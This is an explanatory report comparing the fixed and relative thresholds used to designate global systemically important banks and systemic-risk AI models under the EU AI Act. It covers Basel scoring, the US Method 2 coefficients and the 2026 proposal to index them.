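# Fixed and relative thresholds for designating systemic-risk AI models over time, with lessons from bank designation

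## How banks and AI models are designated for extra duties

Regulators use designation to place extra duties on the few firms or products whose troubles would spread furthest, while the rest stay under the ordinary rules. To decide which to designate, a regulator needs something to measure, such as size or market share, and a threshold for designation.

Since 2011, financial regulators have named a small group of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. Because banks and models both grow, regulators in each field have to decide whether and how the threshold for designation should change over time.

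### What follows for a bank

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries, publishes the list of G-SIBs every November. The list is based on a scoring method from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international capital rules. The Committee scores each bank in a large sample on its shares of worldwide totals, and banks above a cutoff go on the list. Supervisors may also add a bank by judgment, though the Committee expects them to override the score only rarely.

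The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019) explains why these banks are singled out. A bank that chooses its risks for its own profit has little reason to consider the damage its collapse would do to everyone else. If investors also expect a government to rescue the bank, they watch it less closely, and it can take even more risk. The Committee scores the impact of a failure, not its likelihood, so a large, cautious bank can score far higher than a small, reckless one.

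The main consequence of designation is extra capital. The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* (2019) requires a G-SIB to hold additional common equity, which is essentially shareholders' own money and the first to absorb losses. The amount is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans and investments count for more than safe ones. The percentage depends on which of five "buckets" the bank's score falls into. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) gives the number of banks in each bucket for the 29 banks on the list of 25 November 2026.

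| Bucket | Extra common equity (% of risk-weighted assets) | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1 (JP Morgan Chase) |
| 3 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 16 |

The Committee deliberately leaves the top bucket empty so that the largest banks can see how much more capital they would need if they grew further. If a bank ever enters that bucket, the Committee will add another above it, at 4.5%.

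Only two banks changed bucket in 2026. BNP Paribas of France moved up from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and its new requirement will be 2% from 1 January 2028 (BNP Paribas, 2026). Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group of Japan moved down from bucket 2, and its surcharge falls to 1% (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). Each move changes the surcharge by half a percentage point, which is €5 billion of shareholders' money for a bank with €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets. BNP Paribas also has a separate buffer under a European category for other systemically important institutions. That buffer will reach 2% on the same day, but only the higher of the two applies.

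Capital is the most visible duty, but the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) sets out others. G-SIBs must meet a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, which requires enough capital and suitable debt for authorities to impose losses on investors instead of taxpayers if a bank fails. They must plan for their own orderly collapse, and senior regulators review those plans. Supervisors also expect more of their risk management, data and internal controls. A bank that falls short of its extra capital requirement must agree a plan to restore the capital, and faces limits on its dividends until it is restored.

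### What follows for an AI model

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through its AI Office. Providers have further duties only if their model falls into the systemic-risk category.

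The provider must start by telling the Commission. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* gives the wording: notice is due "without delay" and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The continuing duties are in Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The provider has to:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
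- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack.

A provider may rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. Otherwise, it must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

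A G-SIB mostly has to hold extra capital, in an amount that rises with its score, while the provider of a designated AI model mostly has to investigate the model's risks and act on the findings. The AI Act also has no buckets, so a model just over the threshold brings the same duties as one a hundred times larger. The Basel score covers a whole banking group, but the AI Act classifies each model separately, so a company can have one model in the category and several outside it.

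### Training compute and the line at 10^25

The AI Act bases its threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers train a model by running it over a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP, after the format in which computers usually store the numbers involved.

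Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 over a week at that speed.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 of these chips. After five weeks the total is 10,000 × 5 × 1.9 × 10^20, or 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. After six weeks it is 1.14 × 10^25. Real chips run below their rated speed, so an actual run of this size would take longer. Numbers this large are usually compared by order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so 10^25 is one order of magnitude above 10^24 and one below 10^26.

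Under Article 51(2) of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a model with those capabilities is classified as a systemic-risk model. The invented model in this example comes under the presumption after six weeks of training, but not after five.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

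There is some disagreement about what to include in the total. A recital to the Act (an explanatory passage that precedes the articles) counts the main training run, called pre-training, and later work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute of pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, and because other developers may fine-tune the same model many times. The choice can change the result only for models near the threshold. The five-week model, for example, stays under 10^25 with 1% added but exceeds it with 14%. Heim and Koessler's argument relies on proportions from 2024, and it weakens to the extent that companies shift compute from pre-training to later stages.

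Heim and Koessler give mostly practical reasons for using compute, even though the law is concerned with what a model can do. Compute is easy to calculate, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and it tends to rise with capability. It also tracks cost, which keeps small developers out of scope as long as large training runs remain expensive. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, whereas the bank score relies on past data. BNP Paribas's new bucket, for example, is based on data from the end of 2025 and raises the bank's requirement in 2028. An AI provider may have to notify the Commission before its model is finished.

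Heim and Koessler also say that compute is a crude proxy for risk, because some large models may pose little danger and some small ones a good deal. They would use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look, and would generally base the choice of safeguards on evaluations of the model itself.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this rule. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and makes no changes to Articles 51 to 55. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the consolidated text as of that date, still gives the figure of 10^25, with no amendment marked.

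### Four ways a line can behave

A line drawn today will meet a different field in a few years. There are four basic ways for it to respond.

A **fixed** threshold is a number that stays the same until someone changes it. A **relative** threshold is set by comparing firms or models with one another, so it moves when they do. An **indexed** threshold changes on a schedule according to a published formula or statistic, as some tax brackets rise with inflation. A threshold **revised by an authority** changes when an official body decides to change it, and that body chooses the new level.

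An invented example shows how much the results of fixed and relative thresholds can differ over time. Ten firms have sizes of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and a regulator wants to designate the largest three. Any threshold between 70 and 80 will do that. Every firm then doubles in size, and later doubles again, so their relative sizes stay the same.

Suppose the fixed line is 75. The relative line applies to any firm with more than 14% of the combined size of all ten, which is 77 at the start. The indexed line starts at 75 and rises by 50% each time the firms double in size. In the last case, the authority also starts with a line of 75, leaves it there after the first doubling, then reviews it after the second and raises it to 250.

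| Type of line | At the start | After one doubling | After two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 firms above 75 | 7 firms above 75 | 9 firms above 75 |
| Relative | 3 firms above 77 | 3 firms above 154 | 3 firms above 308 |
| Indexed | 3 firms above 75 | 5 firms above 112.5 | 6 firms above 168.75 |
| Revised by an authority | 3 firms above 75 | 7 firms above 75 | 4 firms above 250 |

Under the fixed line, an arrangement meant for a few firms ends up covering nearly all of them, although no regulator decided to widen it. The indexed line slows this down, and how much depends on the index. If the line had doubled when the firms doubled in size, the count would have stayed at three. When an authority can change the line, the result depends on the timing and content of its decision, and the line stays fixed until it acts.

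The relative line keeps the number of designated firms steady, but it lets firms grow much larger without extra duties. The firm that began at 50 has reached 200 after two doublings, twice the size of the largest firm at the start, and is still exempt. That exemption is right if a firm is dangerous because of its place among the others. But if a size of 80 was dangerous in itself, nine firms are now dangerous and the relative line misses six of them.

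A firm can also end up above a relative line without changing. Suppose that, at the start, the firm of size 100 closes and nobody takes over its business. The combined size drops from 550 to 450, so the 14% line drops from 77 to 63, and the firm of size 70 is now above it.

The bank regime uses a relative threshold. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2025) describes the cutoff and bucket boundaries as fixed at the end of 2012, but the scores they apply to are shares of a total that changes as the banks change. There were 29 G-SIBs each year from 2024 to 2026.

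Article 51(2) sets a fixed threshold, which the Commission can amend, but the category it is used for is relative. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers on the law, places a model in the systemic-risk category if it is one of the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. The most advanced models of one year are seldom the most advanced of the next, so the group of models this describes changes over time. The threshold for the presumption that places most of them in the category stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

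## How a bank's score is measured as a share of the global total

A bank's G-SIB score is its average share of the business that the world's largest banks do between them.

### The calculation

The Basel Committee uses a sample of banks to represent the global banking sector. The sample includes the 75 largest banks by total exposures, roughly everything a bank has lent, invested or committed, with safe assets counted in full. Banks that were G-SIBs the year before normally stay in the sample, and national supervisors can add others. Each bank reports its year-end figures for 13 indicators, converted into euros.

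The indicators fall into five categories, and each category makes up 20% of the score.

| Category | Indicators and their weights | Why it matters if the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Other banks cannot quickly take over a very large business |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims on other countries (10%), liabilities to other countries (10%) | Authorities in many countries have to coordinate |
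| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, securities outstanding (6.67% each) | Losses spread to the institutions that have contracts with the bank |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) | Customers struggle to find another provider |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives, Level 3 assets, trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67% each) | Winding the bank down takes more time and money |

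Assets under custody are securities that a bank keeps safe for its clients. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. Level 3 assets rarely trade, so the bank has to estimate their value with models and assumptions.

The Committee decided against using a statistical model of each bank's contribution to systemic risk because it thought such models were at a very early stage and doubted that their results were robust.

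For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 basis points for that indicator. The Committee then averages the indicators within each category, averages the five categories, and rounds to the nearest whole basis point. In the substitutability category, custody and payments each count twice as much as underwriting or trading volume.

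The Basel Committee illustrated an earlier, 12-indicator version of the rule with an invented bank. The bank has total exposures of €2,000 billion, out of €80,000 billion for the whole sample, so its size score is 2,000 ÷ 80,000 × 10,000, or 250. The other indicators are scored the same way.

| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 |
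| Substitutability | 500, 2,000, 10 | 836.7, reduced to 500 |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 |
| **Average of the five** | | **282.5, rounded to 283** |

The score of 2,000 is for custody, where this bank holds a fifth of the securities that the sample banks hold for clients. When the Committee tested the method on three years of data, it found that substitutability had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody. It therefore capped the substitutability score at 500.

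A bank qualifies as a G-SIB at a score of 130 basis points. Bucket 1 runs from 130 to 229, bucket 2 from 230 to 329, and so on in steps of 100 up to bucket 5, which starts at 530. The invented bank falls in bucket 2 and must hold an extra 1.5% in capital. Without the cap, it would score 350, fall in bucket 3 and have to hold an extra 2%.

### A fixed cutoff and a moving total

In its 2013 standard, the Basel Committee fixed the cutoff and the bucket boundaries but decided to update the denominators every year.

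The Committee set the cutoff and bucket boundaries using what it called policy judgment, informed by empirical analysis, so that the highest occupied bucket would carry an extra capital requirement of 2.5%. The cutoff of 130 is therefore not an estimate of the point at which a bank's failure becomes dangerous. The Committee published the numbers in November 2013, a year earlier than planned, so that banks could calculate their own scores before the first assessment that would count.

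The Committee originally planned to freeze the denominators until it finished its first three-year review. This would have given banks an absolute target, because a bank that cut its business by a tenth would have cut its score by a tenth, whatever its rivals did. The Committee gave two reasons for dropping the plan.

Exchange rates are one factor that can change a bank's score even when its business has not changed. Suppose euro-area banks hold a quarter of the global total, and the euro weakens so that every other currency buys 10% more euros. With a frozen denominator, a bank outside the euro area with a score of 210 would rise to 231 and move up to bucket 2. With an updated denominator, the total also rises by 7.5%, so the bank's score rises only to 215. Updating the denominator does not remove the currency effect, however, because a euro-area bank that also started at 210 drops to 195.

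The other reason was what the Committee called "cliff effects", or sudden changes in scores when it updates a denominator after several years. Suppose every bank grows by 4% a year and the denominator stays frozen for three years. A bank that starts at 220 rises to 229, then 238, then 247, and enters bucket 2 in the second year. When the Committee updates the denominator, the score falls back to 220, because the bank's share of the actual total never changed.

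With annual updates, a bank's score depends on its growth compared with everyone else's. In *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics*, a study of the method's first ten years, Libertucci, Araujo and colleagues (2024) found that the denominators grew by an average of 42% between 2013 and 2022. Growth of that size would affect the score of a bank at 200 basis points very differently depending on which banks grow. For simplicity, this example assumes that the bank has the same share of every indicator.

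| What happens | New score | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| The bank stands still and the total grows by 42% | 141 | 1 |
| The bank and the total both grow by 42% | 200 | 1 |
| The bank grows by 42% and its rivals stand still | 282 | 2 |

In the first case, the score is 200 ÷ 1.42, or about 141. If the total grew by 55% instead, the bank's score would fall to 129 and the bank would leave the list without having shrunk. In the last case, the score is slightly less than 200 × 1.42 because the bank's own growth adds to the total.

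Real denominators do not all grow at the same rate. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page gives every total since the end of 2013, in billions of euros. Here are some of them:

| Indicator | End of 2013 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 66,313 | 112,282 | +69% |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 15,801 | 26,525 | +68% |
| Assets within the financial system | 7,718 | 11,305 | +46% |
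| Assets under custody | 100,012 | 227,864 | +128% |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 639,988 | 715,872 | +12% |
| Level 3 assets | 595 | 756 | +27% |

A bank that began these 11 years with 200 basis points in each indicator, and whose own amounts did not change, would now have 88 for custody and 179 for derivatives. Some of the growth in the global totals comes from the Committee's decision to count banks' insurance subsidiaries in several indicators, starting with the 2021 data.

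The table also shows that the same share can represent different amounts of money over time. A share of 1.3%, or 130 basis points, equalled about €862 billion of total exposures at the end of 2013 and about €1,460 billion at the end of 2024. Total exposures make up only a fifth of the score, so neither amount is a cutoff by itself, but a bank now needs much larger exposures than in 2013 for them to contribute the same amount to its score.

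### A ceiling on the number of banks

A threshold based on shares limits how many banks can reach it. The sample banks' shares of each indicator add up to 100%, or 10,000 basis points, so their overall scores also add up to 10,000. If every G-SIB needs a score of at least 130, there can be at most 76 G-SIBs (10,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 76.9).

This calculation leaves out the cap on substitutability, which can only lower scores, and supervisors' power to add banks by judgment. It also ignores rounding, which counts a score of 129.5 as 130 and so raises the ceiling to 77 banks. A share-of-total rule for AI models would have a similar ceiling, whereas any number of models can exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

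The number of G-SIBs depends on how unevenly the banks divide the business, and it has been steady because that unevenness has changed little. If the sample were 75 banks of equal size, each would score 133 and all of them would be G-SIBs. If one giant bank did nearly all the business, it could be the only one. The ceiling is too far above the actual number of G-SIBs to explain why that number has been steady.

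The FSB's first list, in November 2011, had 29 banks, and the list a year later had 28. According to Libertucci and colleagues, the number was always 29 or 30 in the assessments that used data from 2013 to 2022. The 2026 list had 29. In the assessments for 2013 to 2022, 25 banks were G-SIBs every time. Toronto-Dominion, Royal Bank of Canada, China Construction Bank and Agricultural Bank of China joined, while BBVA of Spain and UniCredit of Italy left.

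The same framework also contains a fixed threshold. Banks with total exposures above €200 billion have to publish their indicators, even if they are too small for the main sample. The Committee chose that figure in 2013 to make sure it covered the 75 largest banks. It covered 86 banks that year and 107 by 2022, because the threshold stayed the same while banks grew.

A change to this rule was under discussion in late 2026. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that a threshold of €350 billion could spare 24 banks from reporting, about 60% of the banks outside the main sample that must report. If the original €200 billion threshold had risen in line with the sample's total exposures, it would have reached about €339 billion by the end of 2024. Raising it to €350 billion would therefore make up for roughly 11 years of growth in one step.

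### Totals and scores from 2013 to 2022

Libertucci and colleagues work at central banks and other authorities that participate in the Basel Committee. They used the figures from which the official scores are calculated, limited to the 12 indicators that banks had reported consistently since 2013. They left out trading volume, which the Committee added only with the data for 2021.

The denominators rose by 42% on average, but individual denominators changed by very different amounts. Total exposures grew by about 55%. Derivatives fell by 18% up to 2020 and then recovered to almost their 2013 level. Underwriting fell by about a quarter in 2022 alone.

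Part of the growth occurred because the euro lost value over the decade, which made the same business in dollars or yuan worth more euros. At constant 2013 exchange rates, the totals still rose, but by less. The effect was especially large between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021, when the denominators grew by an average of 14.9%. Exchange rates accounted for 5.6 percentage points of that, and the new definitions explained much of the rest.

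Growth also varied by region. Indicators for European banks rose by an average of only 3% over the period, compared with 141% for banks outside Europe and the Americas. Europe's share of the denominators dropped from 47% to 35%. As a group, European banks were close to the first case in the example above, losing share because their indicators barely grew while the total rose. Some of this reflects changes in the sample, since several European banks dropped out and more Asian banks came in.

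The average score of G-SIBs fell by 12 basis points, or 5%, while the average for the other banks in the sample rose by 1.5 basis points, or 2.6%. Among 61 banks in the sample at both the start and the end, scores fell for 18 of the 27 that began as G-SIBs and rose for 24 of the other 34.

Most of the fall came from the complexity category, which lowered the average G-SIB score by 8.5 basis points. G-SIBs reduced their derivatives by 10.5% and their trading and available-for-sale securities by 11%, while the other banks increased theirs by 30% and 79%, from much lower levels. Size contributed almost nothing to the fall.

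One would expect this pattern if the capital surcharge encouraged banks to become less systemically important, but banks had other reasons to change after the financial crisis. To separate the effects, the researchers compared G-SIBs with other banks before and after the rules began, using data on 126 banks from 22 countries between 2010 and 2022. They controlled for conditions in each country and year. Relative to their size, G-SIBs cut their derivatives, Level 3 assets and securities more than other banks did, but their claims on other countries grew faster. The researchers found no evidence that G-SIBs had grown more slowly overall, and they described their findings as "not conclusive".

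Window dressing can also distort the scores. They mostly depend on a bank's position on one day of the year, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking temporarily just before that day. Libertucci and colleagues cite evidence that derivatives and repos (short-term loans backed by securities) tend to fall significantly at year-end. The true totals may therefore be higher than the reported ones, and if G-SIBs window-dress more than other banks, this may explain part of the fall in their scores. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments to address window dressing and a consultation on its review of the whole scoring method.

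### Objections to scoring by share

A correction to one bank's figures changes every other bank's score, because the denominator includes all the banks' figures. The Basel Committee acknowledges this, but says that late changes to the data have typically been too small to move any bank to a different bucket.

Suppose a bank that reported 3% of total exposures finds that it overstated them and cuts its figure by 10%. The total falls by 0.3%, so another bank's size score rises from 200 to 200.6 basis points. Size is a fifth of the overall score, so that bank's final score rises by about 0.1 basis points. This could matter only to a bank almost exactly on a boundary. The Committee also checks the data between June and August each year before it calculates the scores.

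The complaint that a bank's score depends on what its rivals do is harder to dismiss. If rivals shrink and the global total falls by 13%, a bank whose own business hasn't changed sees its score rise from 200 to 230 and has to hold another half a percentage point of capital. A bank's score can rise even if it deliberately reduces its business, as long as others reduce theirs faster. Banks also cannot plan precisely, because the Committee calculates the final scores in August, long after the end of the year they cover.

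The best defence of this feature is that a bank's importance partly depends on its rivals. The Basel Committee argues that the larger a bank's share of global activity, the harder it is for others to replace it quickly. If several large custodians left the market, customers of the remaining ones would have fewer alternatives, so those custodians should score higher. The argument is weaker for complexity, because a bank's hard-to-value assets do not become harder to wind down when another bank sells its own.

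In practice, the FSB has attributed bucket changes to the banks' own business. When two banks moved up and one moved down in 2025, the FSB (2025) said the changes largely reflected the complexity of the banks' activities. It gave a similar explanation for the two changes in 2026, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Neither explanation separates the effect of a bank's own actions from that of its rivals' actions, so this is only weak evidence that rivals' conduct matters little.

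The most serious objection is that the scores would give no warning of a boom in which all the large banks expanded together. Libertucci and colleagues point out that if every bank in the sample doubled all its indicators, no score would change, even though the banks would have become more important relative to the world economy. The Committee says its reference point is the global economy, but the denominators contain only the sample banks' business.

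One reply is that the surcharge still grows with the banks because it is a percentage of risk-weighted assets. A G-SIB that doubles in size at the same level of risk has to hold twice as much extra capital in euros. However, the surcharge does not apply to banks just below the cutoff.

Another reply is that this has not been a problem so far. The researchers recalculated the scores as if the denominators had grown at the same rate as world GDP, global banking assets, or the combined assets of banks and other financial intermediaries. On all three measures, the average G-SIB became less important over the period. When they instead held the denominators and exchange rates at their 2013 values, the average score fell at first, levelled off in 2015 and 2016, and then rose above its starting level. G-SIBs had therefore grown in absolute terms, but more slowly than the world economy and financial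 system.

The comparison with GDP is right if governments and markets can absorb larger failures as the economy grows, but not if the danger comes from the absolute size of a failure. Even if the comparison is right, the good result came from what happened during the decade, not from the scoring method. The banks' scores would have been the same if they had all outgrown the world economy at the same rate.

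Between 2013 and 2022, banks large enough to publish their indicators but too small for the main sample increased their share of combined Level 3 assets from 2% to 14%. The denominators exclude these banks, so the official scores understate how much share the G-SIBs lost to them.

The Committee can respond to such changes because its rules call for a review of the method, cutoff and sample size every three years. Reviews have changed the indicators but not the cutoff. US regulators also calculate a second score, Method 2, which multiplies most dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, so it rises when all banks grow together.

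## The US score with fixed coefficients and the plan to index it

Each of the eight US G-SIBs has two scores. One follows the share-based Basel formula, and the other multiplies most dollar amounts by coefficients that have not changed since 2015. Both use mostly the same figures, so comparing them shows how a relative and a fixed method treat the same growth.

### Two scores for each bank

The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own these banks, and its *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015) require the largest US banking groups to calculate a Method 1 score, which is close to the Basel score. A group that reaches 130 basis points is a G-SIB and must also calculate a Method 2 score. Each score leads to a capital surcharge, and the group must hold the higher of the two, which is usually the one from Method 2.

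The exact cutoff made no difference to the US list in 2015. The eighth-highest Method 1 score was 146 and the ninth-highest was 51, so any cutoff between them would have picked the same eight banks. The Federal Reserve chose 130 to match the international standard.

Method 2 replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term wholesale funding. This is money that a bank borrows for short periods, largely from financial firms and big investors, who may all withdraw it at once in a crisis. The other four categories keep the same indicators, but the bank multiplies each dollar amount by a fixed coefficient instead of dividing it by the latest global total. The Federal Reserve calculated each coefficient as follows:

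coefficient = indicator weight ÷ (global total in euros × 1.3350) × 10,000 × 2

For most indicators, the global total is the average of the end-2012 and end-2013 figures. The exchange rate of 1.3350 dollars per euro is the average for 2011 to 2013. Size has a weight of 20% and a global total of €67,736 billion, so every $100 billion of total exposures adds 4.42 points. A bank with exposures of $2,000 billion gets 88 points for size in any year, regardless of what other banks do. Level 3 assets, which are hard to value, add 161 points per $100 billion, mainly because their global total is much smaller.

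The fixed coefficient has the same effect as a frozen denominator. The final "× 2" helps explain why Method 2 usually gives a higher surcharge than Method 1. The difference between the two scores was therefore part of the original design, and only a change in that difference is a sign of drift.

For the funding score, by contrast, the bank divides its short-term wholesale funding, weighted by type and maturity, by its own risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. If both amounts grow at the same rate, the score does not change.

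In 2015 the Federal Reserve estimated both scores for the eight banks. The surcharges in this table follow from the rule's score bands.

| Bank | Method 1 score | Method 1 surcharge | Method 2 score | Method 2 surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 473 | 2.5% | 857 | 4.5% |
| Citigroup | 409 | 2.0% | 714 | 3.5% |
| Bank of America | 311 | 1.5% | 559 | 3.0% |
| Goldman Sachs | 248 | 1.5% | 585 | 3.0% |
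| Morgan Stanley | 224 | 1.0% | 545 | 3.0% |
| Wells Fargo | 197 | 1.0% | 352 | 2.0% |
| Bank of New York Mellon | 149 | 1.0% | 213 | 1.0% |
| State Street | 146 | 1.0% | 275 | 1.5% |

Method 2 gave a higher surcharge for every bank except Bank of New York Mellon, where the two were equal.

### Why the Federal Reserve fixed the coefficients

When the Federal Reserve proposed the rule in December 2014, both methods used global totals that changed every year. Several commenters objected that a bank's score would not fall if the bank and its rivals shrank at the same rate. They also pointed out that a strong dollar would raise the scores of US banks for reasons unrelated to risk.

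The Federal Reserve accepted these arguments for Method 2. With fixed coefficients, a bank can predict how a change in its business will affect its score. If the bank with exposures of $2,000 billion cuts them to $1,800 billion, its size score falls from 88 to 80, even if every rival makes the same cut. A bank can also calculate its score as soon as it has its own year-end figures, without waiting for the new global totals. The Federal Reserve expected Method 2 to set the surcharge in most cases, so predictability would be most useful there for planning capital.

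It kept the relative approach for Method 1 because shares are less sensitive to general economic conditions and are comparable across countries.

In the rule, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that economic growth could raise Method 2 scores without any increase in systemic risk. It considered dividing the scores by the rate of economic growth but gave two reasons for not doing so automatically. First, the adjustment would raise scores in a recession, so banks might need more capital just when losses were making it scarce. Second, the Federal Reserve doubted that any simple formula could remove background growth from such different indicators without distorting what they measure.

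Instead, it promised to review the coefficients periodically. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues (2026) complain in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note published by a trade group for the eight banks, that this review did not happen until 2026.

The Basel Committee gave up its own plan to freeze denominators partly because scores could change suddenly at each update. The US coefficients have been frozen for more than a decade, so any update is likely to be large.

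### How the two scores drift apart

If a bank, the economy and the world's other large banks all grow by 5% a year, the bank's share-based score stays flat, but the part of its Method 2 score that comes from fixed coefficients rises by about 63% in ten years (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

The full Method 2 score rises more slowly because the funding score is a ratio. Funding has made up roughly 30% of the eight banks' combined Method 2 scores, so this example uses that share.

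| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 score | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Method 1 surcharge | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Method 2, fixed-coefficient part | 350 | 447 | 570 |
| Method 2, funding part | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Method 2 score | 500 | 597 | 720 |
| Method 2 surcharge | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The total Method 2 score rises by 44%. The capital requirement rises by more, because the bank's risk-weighted assets have grown too. If the bank starts with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, its Method 2 requirement rises from $25 billion to $57 billion. Under Method 1, it would rise from $15 billion to $24 billion, in line with the bank's growth.

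The real scores began to diverge later than this example suggests. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the combined Method 1 and Method 2 scores of the eight banks moved largely in parallel until the end of 2019. From then until the end of 2024, the Method 2 scores rose by 18%, or 3.4% a year, while the Method 1 scores fell by 3%. The banks' balance sheets grew well above their earlier trend after the COVID-19 pandemic began and monetary and fiscal measures followed. Other large banks grew too, so the US banks' shares hardly changed.

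The effect on individual banks can be large. In December 2025, *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025) reported that JPMorgan Chase's US surcharge was double its Basel one. A year later, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reported that the gap between the US and Basel surcharges was the widest on record, and that six of the eight banks had a higher surcharge under the US rules.

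### The proposal of March 2026

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed to lower the coefficients once and then adjust them every year.

For the one-time change, the Federal Reserve would divide the coefficients in the four shared categories by 1.2, because Method 2 scores had grown by about 20 percentage points more than Method 1 scores since the end of 2019. This would reduce each coefficient by a sixth, so $100 billion of total exposures would add 3.69 points to a bank's score instead of 4.42. The Federal Reserve argues that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept" and that part of the rise in Method 2 scores came from the method and not from the banks.

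After that, the Federal Reserve would index the coefficients to nominal US gross domestic product (GDP), the dollar value of the economy's output before adjusting for inflation. It would lower the coefficients as the three-year average of GDP grows. If the rule took effect in 2027, the first adjustment would come in 2028. The Federal Reserve would divide average GDP for 2025 to 2027 by average GDP for 2024 to 2026, then divide the coefficients by the result.

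If average GDP had grown by 5%, the size coefficient would fall from 3.69 to 3.51. A bank whose exposures had grown from $2,000 billion to $2,100 billion would keep a size score of 74. A bank's score would rise if its exposures had grown faster than the economy and fall if they had grown more slowly.

The three-year average smooths sudden changes. If nominal growth jumped from 4% to 10% in one year, the average would rise by only about 6%, and the coefficients would catch up over the following two years.

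The Federal Reserve would make no adjustment if the three-year average of GDP growth was negative. This addresses its 2015 objection, because the index could never raise the coefficients in a recession. The index would still reflect cumulative growth since the rule took effect, so the coefficients would not fall again until average GDP had recovered from the decline.

The proposal also asks for views on an alternative that would adjust the coefficients only for inflation, both since 2015 and in future. It would use the consumer price index CPI-W, which US regulators already use in several other banking rules. Consumer prices usually rise more slowly than nominal GDP, so the score of a bank that grew with the economy would still rise. If nominal GDP and the bank both grew 5% a year and consumer prices rose 2.5% a year, the fixed-coefficient part of the bank's score would rise by about 27%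 in ten years, compared with 63% without any adjustment.

The Federal Reserve also wants Method 2 to multiply the dollar amount of short-term funding by a coefficient instead of dividing it by risk-weighted assets. It argues that the present ratio gives a lower score to a bank with more risk-weighted assets, even if the bank relies on the same amount of unstable funding. The change would expose the funding score to the same drift as the rest of Method 2, so the index would have to cover it too. The new coefficient would bring funding back to about 20% of total scores, the weight the Federal Reserve originally intended.

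Volkova (2026) reported in *Clash of titans* that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. Banks with large risk-weighted assets have the most to lose, because the present formula divides their funding by those assets.

The proposal would also narrow the score bands, so that a small change in a score would no longer move the surcharge by half a percentage point. It would average several indicators over the year, which would make window dressing at year-end less useful.

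### Which growth should count

Comments on the proposal closed on 18 June 2026. The banks' trade groups and the non-profit Better Markets disagreed most about the one-time cut. The trade groups wanted a much larger one, and Better Markets wanted none. The CFA Institute Systemic Risk Council also commented.

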